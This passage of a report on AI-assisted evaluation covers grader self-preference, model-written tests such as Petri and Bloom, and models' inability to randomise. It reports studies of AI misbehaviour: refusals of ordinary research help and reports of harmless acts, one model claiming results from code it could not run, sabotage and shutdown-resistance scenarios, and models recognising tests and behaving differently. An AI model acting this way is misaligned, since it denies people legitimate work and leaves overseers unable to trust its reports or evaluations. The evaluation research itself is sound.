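All four model families did better with their own grader, by 6.7 points on average (95 per cent interval 5.3 to 8.4). Blind human verdicts on a subset of the pairs didn't account for the effect, but they were only a rough check because the two annotators agreed on just two-thirds of the items they labelled. The models date from 2024, so the effect may be a different size in current ones. The comparison of medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* follows the same logic.

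Awuni and colleagues also tested whether familiarity could explain the favouritism. Earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Wataoka and colleagues, had linked self-preference to low perplexity, meaning that the grader can easily predict the text. Graders gave word fragments in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to those in other families' answers. Adding this predictability to the statistical model reduced the same-family effect by 61 per cent. A grader might therefore favour models in its own family without recognising them, in which case removing the models' names from the answers wouldn't help. The reduction doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because family resemblance could produce both.

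### When the grader's own answer is wrong

Tasks with checkable answers give the cleanest test of whether self-preference is deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with names hidden and each pair shown in both orders. To measure accuracy, the researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, so a model's vote for itself was legitimate if its answer was right and harmful if it was wrong.

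Models that were better at the tasks were also better graders, and when they preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right 97 per cent of the time. This measure somewhat overstates how well strong models grade, because a model that has the right answer in 95 per cent of the pairs can score 95 per cent by always choosing its own answer.

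When its own answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger models were wrong less often than weaker ones, but when they were wrong they tended to choose their own answer more often. A strong grader may therefore be a good choice for most questions but a poor one for those it gets wrong itself.

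Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, objected that these votes might have nothing to do with authorship. A grader that can't solve a problem may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote it. As a control, they took each question the grader got wrong, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and asked the grader to compare that with the same opponent's answer. They measured self-preference as how much more likely the grader was to vote for its own wrong answer than for the other model's.

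With the control, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons reproducing four earlier studies, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The table gives some examples.

| Grader and task | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | 20 points | 20 |
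| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice | 62% | 19 points | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple choice | 65% | 23 points | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 36% | 0 points | 145 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | −18 points | 59 |

Some large models still showed a sizeable bias, though the numbers of questions are small. More of the bias also remained on open-ended tasks than in mathematics. Other language models judged which answer was better on the open-ended tasks, so these labels may contain errors that the graders share.

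The control shows whether authorship is the cause, which matters to researchers who study whether models recognise their own output. An evaluator also has to worry about the other 90 per cent. A grader that tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer will pass it whoever wrote it, which favours whichever target model makes more mistakes of that kind, and a model from the grader's own family is a likely candidate.

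### Anthropic's test with labels

Anthropic relies on Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was the grader in the automated behavioural audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 names the risk that a grader will treat a target model more leniently if it recognises the target as Claude, and describes a test for this.

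Graders read transcripts of an AI agent at work and scored how safely it had behaved, from 0 to 10. Some transcripts included unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user or the agent giving itself extra permissions. In the prompt, Anthropic told the graders either that Claude had written the transcript or that another leading model had, though none of the models in the test had written any of them. Only this label changed, so the quality of the behaviour can't explain a difference in average scores. Anthropic ran the test with and without a reminder that the grader was Claude, and with and without written reasoning before the score.

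Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially after the reminder. The difference was under 0.2 points for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview also stayed under 0.2 points and that Sonnet 4.6 fell between Mythos Preview and Haiku 4.5.

A difference of 0.2 points, or 2 per cent of the scale, is negligible when an audit is distinguishing a reckless model from a careful one, but it could matter when two models score almost the same. The test also can't show whether a grader is lenient to Claude or harsh to the rival. The title of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) indicates that labelling an answer as the grader's own or as another model's can shift the verdict.

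The biggest gap is bias that arises without a label, and Anthropic states that the test doesn't cover whether a grader can identify its own work unprompted. In a normal audit, the grader might recognise Claude's style or simply find the text familiar. It might also have learned the same idea of acceptable behaviour as the target model, and so overlook the same faults. Testing for this would require graders from several companies, and ideally people too, to mark unlabelled real transcripts from Claude and other companies' models. Awuni and colleagues' design would then show whether Claude's transcripts do better with Claude graders than with other graders.

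### Training on a grader's output

A target model can also come to resemble its grader through training. Developers often train new models on text from other models. If one of those other models later grades the new model's answers, it may give higher scores for the style and opinions it passed on. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage, and Awuni and colleagues describe it as overlap between the grader and the source of the synthetic training data.

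Researchers can isolate the effect of training data on an AI grader's marks by training two copies of one base model, each on data from a different grader, and having both graders mark both copies. If each grader gives higher marks to the copy trained on its own data, the training data must be the cause, because the copies started out identical.

Evaluators outside the developer usually can't check for this overlap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training sources, which is too general for an outside evaluator to know which graders to avoid. Using a grader from another company doesn't guarantee separation, since that company's model may have supplied some of the data.

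### Errors that graders share

Models with no known connection can still make the same mistakes. Measuring this takes care, because two good models often agree by both being right. If each gets 90 per cent of the questions right and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81 per cent.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. With four options and random errors, that would happen a third of the time. The measure doesn't account for some wrong options being more plausible than others, which would lead even unrelated models to choose the same ones. The correlation was substantially higher between accurate models, between models from the same developer and between models with the same architecture. Goel and colleagues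 (2025) used a measure that also takes account of right answers and of the probabilities that models assign to each option. They too found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. They also found that AI graders favour models that behave like them.

Changing the provider may not make graders' errors much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured shared errors among open and leading commercial models used as graders. Errors were about as correlated between graders from different providers as between graders from the same provider, and more accurate graders didn't necessarily have more independent errors. Similar dependence appeared on two further datasets and in 73 other combinations of graders. This seems to conflict with the same-developer effect that Kim and colleagues found, but their models answered questions with a known key, whereas these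 graders judged which of two answers people would prefer. A shared bias towards confident or tidy answers could affect every provider's models when they judge preferences.

Changing the type of grader doesn't guarantee independence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more computing effort, and the correlation persisted with more expensive versions. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading, similar training and rubrics that leave conventions unstated, but says its data can't distinguish between them. If unstated conventions are the cause, the rubric's writers are partly at fault, and a clearer rubric might help every grader.

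### Order, length and what the remedies remove

The order of two answers can affect a grader's choice more than who wrote them. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, graders chose the first answer 78 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the order, the winner changed in 55 per cent of the pairs, and in 79 per cent with Gemma as the grader. A grader that chose at random would change its verdict only half the time, so random choice can't explain rates above 50 per cent.

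The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This removes the advantage of position, but it doubles the number of gradings and discards the information in every tied pair. A grader that always chose the first answer would produce only ties, and its average would look fair but contain no information, so evaluators should report the share of verdicts that changed. Swapping also doesn't remove self-preference, which both Chen and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues found after swapping.

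Length was less of a problem in *Play Favorites*. Graders gave longer answers higher marks, but the association almost disappeared once Spiliopoulou and colleagues accounted for the human scores, so the higher marks were mostly deserved. Controlling for length hardly changed the estimates of self-preference. Graders can still be easy to fool, however. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a "null" model that gave the same reply to every request achieved top win rates on automatically graded benchmarks.

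Hiding the authors' identities removes the effect of labels, which was measurable for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to do it. It doesn't remove preferences that come from the text itself, and the 86 per cent rate for Qwen2.5-72B came from answers without names. Some researchers also paraphrase the answers to disguise their style. Roytburg and colleagues repeated one such study with their control and found no excess self-preference in two of three models, so paraphrasing would have little to remove in those two.

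Asking the grader to reason before giving a verdict has produced conflicting results. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, and that models trained for long reasoning had the lowest rates. Roytburg and colleagues, using the control for difficult questions, found that the benefit was inconsistent and that Qwen models became more biased. Reasoning may mostly help a grader solve the problem, which would make it more accurate but not more impartial.

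Using graders from a different family than the model being graded avoids direct family favouritism. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues tested, changing the mix of families altered 18.5 per cent of the pairwise results compared with a balanced panel, so the choice of graders can decide a close contest. But mixing families doesn't remove the errors they all share, and a panel may add little to its best member. In the psychosis study, the three-model jury agreed with the human consensus at 0.74, while Gemini alone reached 0.75. The jury did protect against picking the weakest grader, Kimi, which scored 0.56.

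The evidence on rubrics, which replace a general question about quality with specific ones, is mixed. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no visible self-preference when graders used a rubric, but Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues that found same-family preference in rubric-based grading. A rubric probably works best when each item is plainly present or absent in a reply, such as a recommendation to see a doctor. If an item calls for judgement, a grader can still favour one side.

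Only calibration against human marks can, in principle, correct a bias whatever its cause; the other remedies cannot. Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose estimating a grader's self- and family-preference on a sample that people have scored, then subtracting that estimate from the grader's other scores. They recommend sampling separately for each quality being assessed and for answers from inside and outside the grader's family, because the bias differed between them. For example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers more on factual correctness than on most other qualities. An estimate from one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

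## Experiments with tests that AI systems write and run

When a language model writes a test, it determines which situations the target model faces and, in a conversation, which messages it receives. Human marks can correct a grader's bias, but they can't correct mistakes in the test, because those mistakes change the answers being marked.

### Model-written questions

Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran an early large experiment, reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They wanted to find out, for example, whether models would say they wanted to avoid being shut down. They described a trait to a language model and asked it for statements that someone with the trait would agree with and statements that such a person would reject. A second model estimated how well each statement fitted its label of "agree" or "reject", and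 the researchers kept the highest-scoring ones. They built 154 datasets with this and related methods.

Crowdworkers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100 per cent of the labels, sometimes a higher rate than for matching human-written datasets. The datasets also showed behaviour that few people had measured before, such as larger models being more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them.

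These ratings show that individual statements fit their labels, but not that the statements together cover the trait. A filter that keeps the clearest statements probably throws out the unusual ones. The answers are also limited evidence of how a model would act, because a model that says it wouldn't resist being shut down may act differently when it can resist. Later tools therefore put the target model in a situation where it can act.

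### Petri, from seed instruction to score

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that tests a target model in simulated conversations. A researcher first writes a seed instruction, usually a short paragraph. In one of Anthropic's examples, the automated auditor poses as a partner in a wealth management firm and asks the target for investment recommendations. The auditor also plants a file showing that the firm will update the target the next day to favour high-risk investments, which bring in more fees. This tests whether the target tries to protect its current goals from the update.

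The auditor builds a scenario from this paragraph. It writes the target's standing instructions, invents tools such as email or a command line, and sends the first message. When the target uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so no real files or accounts are involved. After each reply, the auditor can continue the conversation, end it, or return to an earlier point and try something else.

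In Petri, a grader called the judge then reads the transcript. It picks out relevant quotations, then writes a summary and scores the target from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic found that the judge invented far fewer details when it had to quote the transcript first.

Anthropic's pilot ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which gave 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target. The averages are useful only for comparing models. Many of the seeds aren't designed to elicit deception, so a model's average deception score is weak evidence of how often it deceives real users. The choice of auditor also mattered, because Gemini 2.5 Pro confused its role with the target's about 10 per cent of the time and made at least one malformed tool call in roughly 30 per cent of transcripts.

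Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. With version 3.0, it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit (Mitchell, May 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions. By default, an audit lasts up to 30 turns, rollback is on, and a filter for unrealistic auditor messages is off. The rollback and filter settings affect the results, so evaluators should report them.

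### Bloom, from a described behaviour to a rate

Petri looks for many kinds of behaviour at once. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool that measures how often a target shows one chosen behaviour. The researcher describes the behaviour and can add example transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. One model expands the description into a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might appear.
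2. A model writes detailed scenarios, including the simulated user and the target's instructions.
3. A model plays out each scenario with the target, simulating the user and any tools, without rolling back.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a second judge writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

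Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by labelling 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of the models they tried, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the 95 per cent interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also refined the judge's prompts by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped the two agree most closely with the human labels. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores, which is reassuring for a measure that depends on a threshold. However, a rank correlation doesn't measure whether a judge is too harsh overall.

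In a second check, the researchers instructed Claude models to show ten quirks, such as flattery or steadily growing enthusiasm, and hid those instructions from the models running the test. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

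This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour that is plainly present. But the researchers used the same description to create each quirk and to tell Bloom what to look for, so the test matched the behaviour unusually closely. A developer who suspects a problem in a real model has no such description, and the behaviour may be rarer or subtler.

### How rollback changes the reported rate

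Rollback lets Petri's auditor try several approaches, but it makes the results harder to count. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built on Petri to test whether three Claude models and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often rolled back when the target refused or showed signs of evaluation awareness. One run of a scenario could therefore contain several versions of the conversation, called branches. If the target mentions a test in the first branch but not in the second, it isn't obvious how to count the run.

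Souly and colleagues measure three rates. The last-branch rate counts only the final version. The any-branch rate counts a run if the behaviour appears in at least one version. The average over branches uses the share of versions in each run that show the behaviour.

Suppose a target has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning a test in any branch. The auditor rolls back after every mention and stops at the first branch without one, or after three branches. Out of eight runs, we'd expect four with no mention, two with one mention and then a clean branch, one with two mentions and then a clean branch, and one with three mentions. The rates would be as follows.

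| Rule | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last branch | 1 of 8 runs | 12.5% |
| Average over branches | (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + ½ + ½ + ⅔ + 1) ÷ 8 | 33% |
| Any branch | 4 of 8 runs | 50% |
| All branches pooled | 7 of 14 branches | 50% |

The last-branch rate is low because the auditor keeps trying until it gets a branch with no mentions, which ends the run. The average is too low because nearly every run with a mention also includes one of these clean branches, which brings the average down.

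The any-branch rate is correct in this case only because the auditor never retries after a clean branch. If it always ran three branches, the rate would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. Differences in the number of branches can therefore distort comparisons between models. Suppose two targets each have a 5 per cent chance of sabotage per branch, but one often refuses and so gets five branches per run while the other gets one. Their any-branch rates would be about 23 and 5 per cent.

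Pooling gives the right answer in this example because every scenario has the same chance of a mention. In practice, some scenarios are more suspicious than others, and pooling gives these more weight because they get more branches. Branches of the same run also share their opening messages and often the target's instructions, so the margin of error has to be calculated with each scenario as a cluster.

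The right rule for counting branches depends on the question. Souly and colleagues use the any-branch rate for sabotage, which makes sense when even one case would matter. They use the last-branch rate to compare their version of Petri with the original, because they want to know how well the auditor can find a conversation in which the target doesn't mention a test. They acknowledge that the auditor may instead find a branch in which the target mentions a test but the auditor doesn't notice. The first branch is the best guide to how often a target would behave in some way without retries, and reporting it requires no extra runs.

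An accurate count of the grader's flags is still misleading if the flags are wrong. The grader flagged a small share of runs for sabotage, but when people read a subset of these, every one was a false alarm. In most of them, the target had made a poor choice and stated a reasonable reason for it. A fully automated report would have included these false alarms in its sabotage rate.

### Tests that suit the model that wrote them

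In the invented medical test, the sibling's wrong painkiller dose went into the answer key and helped model A. Two studies from 2025 found this kind of advantage in real benchmarks. In *Silencer*, Yuan and colleagues found that models scored too well on benchmarks they had written themselves, and traced this to the choice of subject, the wording style and wrong answers in the key. Mixing questions from several models removed most of the advantage. In *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-generated Translation Benchmarks*, Xu and colleagues found that a model gained an advantage when it wrote the test sentences or did the grading, and a larger one when it did both. This was partly because the sentences were too alike.

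Tests of behaviour usually have no answer key, but it still matters which model writes them. Gupta and colleagues asked several models to write 100 political questions each. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, as did Claude Opus 4.1 when it could search the web, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. The tested model's measured political bias could depend on which of these sets it received.

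The model that conducts the conversation can matter even more. When GPT-5 ran the conversations testing for the quirk of growing enthusiasm, the altered and ordinary models differed by only about 1 point out of 10, compared with about 6 points when other models ran them. But GPT-5 was better at simulating complicated technical environments, so no single model was the best choice for every test. The amount of reasoning the evaluator model did also changed the ranking of four Claude models on self-preference. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was only 0.38 across four levels of reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 still ranked as the least biased at nearly every setting, so that result is more reliable than the order of the other three.

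A test with many scenarios can still have narrow coverage. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, for example, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten ideas with four variations on each. In 2025 Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying one that a person had written. Newer models may be better at inventing them. For now, readers have reason to check how many separate ideas a test contains and whether a person or a model came up with them.

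### Scenarios that the target recognises as tests

Simulated conversations contain many clues that they are not real. Anthropic found that Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real chatbot users and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some transcripts included dates from 2024, which a model trained on later data could recognise as false. A target model that notices such clues may behave better than it would in normal use.

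The simplest measure is how often the target mentions that it might be in a test. In AISI's scenarios, the pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so this result is much weaker evidence. A model might also detect a test without mentioning it.

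Souly and colleagues therefore also asked models to tell real conversations from simulated ones. The researchers took records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had their auditor simulate conversations about the same tasks. Shown a real and a simulated conversation side by side, the best model picked out the simulation only 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the stakes were so high. Souly and colleagues call clues from the simulation environment-driven and clues from the scenario itself task-driven. Better simulation can remove environment-driven clues but not task-driven ones, which are part of what the test is about.

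Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found the same divide. They showed an AI judge a simulated conversation next to a real one and measured how often it mistook the simulated one for the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would do so half the time. In scenarios that tempted the target to cheat on a coding task, it did so 4.6 per cent of the time. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the figure to 32.8 per cent. In a scenario about resisting a shutdown, the same materials had almost no effect on their own. A more detailed seed instruction raised the figure from near zero to 15 per cent, and adding the materials raised it to 19.3 per cent.

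Suspicion caused by the task itself may be less damaging than it seems. Souly and colleagues point out that if the same task came up in real use, the target might suspect a test there too, and behave as it did in the evaluation. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real but harmful conversations for tests, which is some evidence for this. The argument fails for a model that can reliably tell tests from real use in high-stakes cases, and future models may be able to.

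Making a scenario more realistic can also make it a weaker test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. The filter and rewritten seeds together cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. Several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Staff who read the transcripts found that this was partly because the temptation now came later and among more ordinary material, and some targets had missed it.

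It isn't yet clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated as the scenarios became more realistic. The result covers one model and one kind of misbehaviour, and even the best scenarios fooled the judge only a third of the time. An add-on to Petri 3.0 makes tests more realistic by running the target inside a real coding agent. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* explains that the target then receives the agent's real instructions and tools, though this only helps with tests of coding agents.

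### Scenarios kept because a model failed them

Evaluators naturally keep the scenarios that produce interesting failures, which helps them find problems but makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose models A and B each answer 60 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, their errors are unrelated, and an evaluator keeps only the 400 questions that A got wrong. B will get about 240 of these right, or 60 per cent, while A will again fail almost all of them if its answers are consistent. Another model from A's family will also do badly, even if it is as accurate as B overall, because it shares many of A's errors. Selecting questions by failure thus reverses the advantage that models usually have on tests written by a model from their own family.

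Behavioural tests carry the same risk. Anthropic suggests trying draft seeds on several models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet because they misbehave more readily. This is an efficient way to check whether a scenario works at all, but one that works on an old model may not work on a newer one. In a study of when models report wrongdoing to outsiders, Anthropic's researchers picked four possible causes by reading transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One was dramatic hints in the documents, such as a remark that a regulator must not find out. These hints had a measurable effect on that model and on Claude Opus 4.1, but on none of the other models tested.

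AISI's results may contain a similar effect. The researchers based their safety-related scenarios on what an earlier version of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had done in trial conversations. In the final test, the Opus 4.5 preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the research, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often. Some of that gap could come from choosing topics that the first two models were known to object to. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice when AISI staff asked for help with their own work.

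An auditor can also look for failures during the conversation. AISI's original prompt gave the auditor the "ultimate goal" of finding misalignment. When the task was to improve a model's mathematics, the auditor sometimes changed it to teaching the model to do pupils' homework for them, which the target models occasionally refused to do. Removing the instruction lowered Sonnet 4.5's refusals but slightly raised those of the Opus 4.5 preview, so the effect of such an instruction is hard to predict and correct for afterwards. It is safer to choose scenarios using one group of models and then compare a different group on them, with a random sample of unselected scenarios as a check.

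### What AI-written tests add

The strongest argument for these tools is speed. Anthropic's researchers once spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning. With Petri they rebuilt it in about 15 minutes, though this comparison somewhat overstates the time saved because they already knew what the test should look like. Gupta and colleagues took a few days to design and run tests of four behaviours on 16 models. They used three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour and model, a total of 19,200, which few teams could write and hold by hand.

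Fresh scenarios also help against contamination, which happens when test questions end up in training data. Bloom writes new scenarios on each run, so a model can't memorise the answers. The model could still learn what such scenarios look like, and Gupta and colleagues warn that evaluation awareness may get worse if developers train on Bloom's output. New scenarios also make a run harder to repeat exactly, so Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish the full configuration with every result.

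Broad searches can find behaviour that nobody set out to test. In Petri's transcripts, models tried to report organisations for things that the documents described as harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. AISI found the refusals while looking for sabotage. Human testers might have found both behaviours, but neither would have been an obvious thing to test for.

Direct comparisons with human-designed tests are rare, and their results differ. Crowdworkers judged Perez and colleagues' items to be about as good as human-written ones. Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order for self-preference as Anthropic's earlier evaluation, but the researchers had given it examples modelled on that evaluation, so the agreement partly reflects those examples. Simulated users have compared less well with real ones, as with the simulated patients in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

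## Randomisation: can a language model assign by chance?

In a trial of the invented model A, the company must assign 900 adults to use model A, model B or their usual sources. If staff choose, they may unintentionally send the more capable people to model A. Random assignment prevents this. On average, it balances the groups on things the staff know about, such as age, and on things they don't, such as patience with computers. It also lets analysts work out how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they see. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for a widely used standard for reporting randomised trials, describes both advantages.

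### Unpredictable, hidden and repeatable

According to the CONSORT guidance, randomisation works only if nobody can predict the sequence and the people enrolling participants can't see it. A recruiter who knows the next place is in the control group can ask a promising volunteer to come back tomorrow.

Researchers hid the allocation sequence in two recent trials of AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a computer generated the sequence, and a team member with no other role in the trial assigned students using sealed, opaque envelopes. In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs*, a trial with kidney patients, a central website assigned each patient to a group only after they had enrolled and completed a first assessment. Both teams assigned people in blocks to keep the group sizes close.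 In a two-group trial with blocks of four, a recruiter who has seen three assignments in a block can work out the fourth, so both teams varied the block size.

The sequence should also be repeatable. A computer's random-number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same program with the same seed always gives the same sequence. An outsider can then confirm that nobody swapped two participants. The seed has to stay secret until enrolment ends.

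### Asking a model for a random answer

A language model picks each fragment of text by a weighted draw. The weights come from training and nothing makes them equal, so a model asked to flip a coin may produce one side more often than the other. Hopkins, Renda and Carbin reported in 2023 that models asked for random numbers didn't spread their answers evenly and often concentrated on one number. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, made 75,600 requests to six models in seven languages. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, three of the models answered 7 about 80 per cent of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is, helped some models and hardly changed others.

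In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to make each kind of uniform random choice 200 times.

| Request | Most common answer | Share of answers | Share if uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number, 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Whole number, 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter, A to Z | G | 47% | 4% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% |

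When the model was told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 per cent of calls. When it was asked for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A all 200 times. Yet it gave the right proportions when asked to describe the distribution. A model's correct explanation of randomisation is therefore no evidence that it can randomise.

Much of the problem comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) avoided sampling noise by calculating the exact probability that models gave each number. He measured unevenness by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make the distribution even. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance for Google's small Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.135 before this training to 0.966 after it. The distribution became less even in all 15 pairs of models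 he compared.

Asking for the whole list at once works somewhat better than asking for one number at a time. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. With 1,000 separate requests, ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When one reply contained all 1,000 numbers, the median model passed 7 per cent of the tests and the best passed 40 per cent. A model writing a list can adjust each answer to compensate for earlier ones, but that also makes the next answer easier to predict. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) asked models for sequences of 20 coin flips, and over 94 per cent of the sequences began with heads. Most models switched between heads and tails about five times in eight flips, whereas a fair coin averages 3.5.

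Newer models don't all fail in the same way. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 spread numbers from −10 to 10 fairly evenly when the request was in English, but collapsed completely when it was in Chinese. Most models did well on random four-digit PINs. An evaluator who tests a model on one wording therefore learns little about how it will respond to another.

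Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tried to make a model's draws match the requested probabilities by using verbalised rejection sampling. The model receives a candidate drawn from a simple source, such as a fair coin, and decides whether to keep it or get a new one. To produce 1s with probability 0.7, it should keep every 1 and about 43 per cent of the 0s. For Llama 3.1 70B, this method cut the average gap between requested and actual probabilities from about 20 percentage points to 6. For an even split between two groups, though, the correct rule is to keep every candidate, because the fair coin already gives the right probabilities and the model can only add errors.

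### Forty participants

Suppose the company runs a small pilot with 40 adults, half of whom should use model A. If it asks a model like GPT-4o for a separate coin flip for each person, with heads meaning model A, about 34 people will get model A and six won't. The result is about as precise as an evenly split trial with 20 people. A recruiter who guesses "model A" for every person will be right 85 per cent of the time.

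When a language model writes out the whole list of assignments, the bias can be larger and harder to notice. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found that GPT-4, at its lowest temperature, often alternated heads and tails. Suppose the 40 adults are 20 couples, and the more confident computer user in each couple signs in first. An alternating list would put all 20 of the more confident users in the model A group. If they get 70 per cent of the test cases right and their partners get 50 per cent, with or without AI, the pilot will show a 20-point benefit from model A even though it had no effect. Each group has exactly 20 people, so a quick check of group sizes would not reveal the problem. A fair shuffle would put all the more confident users in the same group about once in 69 billion trials.

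Five switches in eight flips is a milder pattern, but a recruiter who always guesses that the next assignment will switch would still be right about 71 per cent of the time. If each assignment depends only on the one before, the imbalance between first and second arrivals would typically be about one and a half times as large as with fair flips, so the usual margin of error would be too narrow.

### Letting the model write the program

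A model that can't draw at random can still write a program that does. The program lists "model A" 20 times and "control" 20 times, seeds a random number generator, shuffles the list and saves it. A statistician can read those few lines and rerun them. When Ansari ran his analysis on 200,000 numbers from a seeded generator, their distance from uniform was 0.0087. A sibling of model A could write this program without making the evaluation technically dependent, because anyone can check the list without using the sibling.

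The evaluators still have to confirm that the program ran. In Coronado-Blázquez's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a Python random-number function in its reasoning in more than 60 per cent of cases, and often reported a result from it, although it could not run code. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) describes better record-keeping for an experiment in which models can call a random-number tool. The software stores every draw, and an audit replays the draws and checks that the recorded action matches the model's final reply. A log of tool calls alone wouldn't be enough, because the model can ignore the number it draws.

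The model shouldn't choose the seed either. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested wrote "random" strings that failed a test of uniformity. A biased choice of seed needn't unbalance the groups, because a good generator scrambles it, but a recruiter could guess a predictable seed, such as 42, and reconstruct the list. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) adds that models don't seed a generator from the clock unless told to, and that another part of the software may have fixed the seed already.

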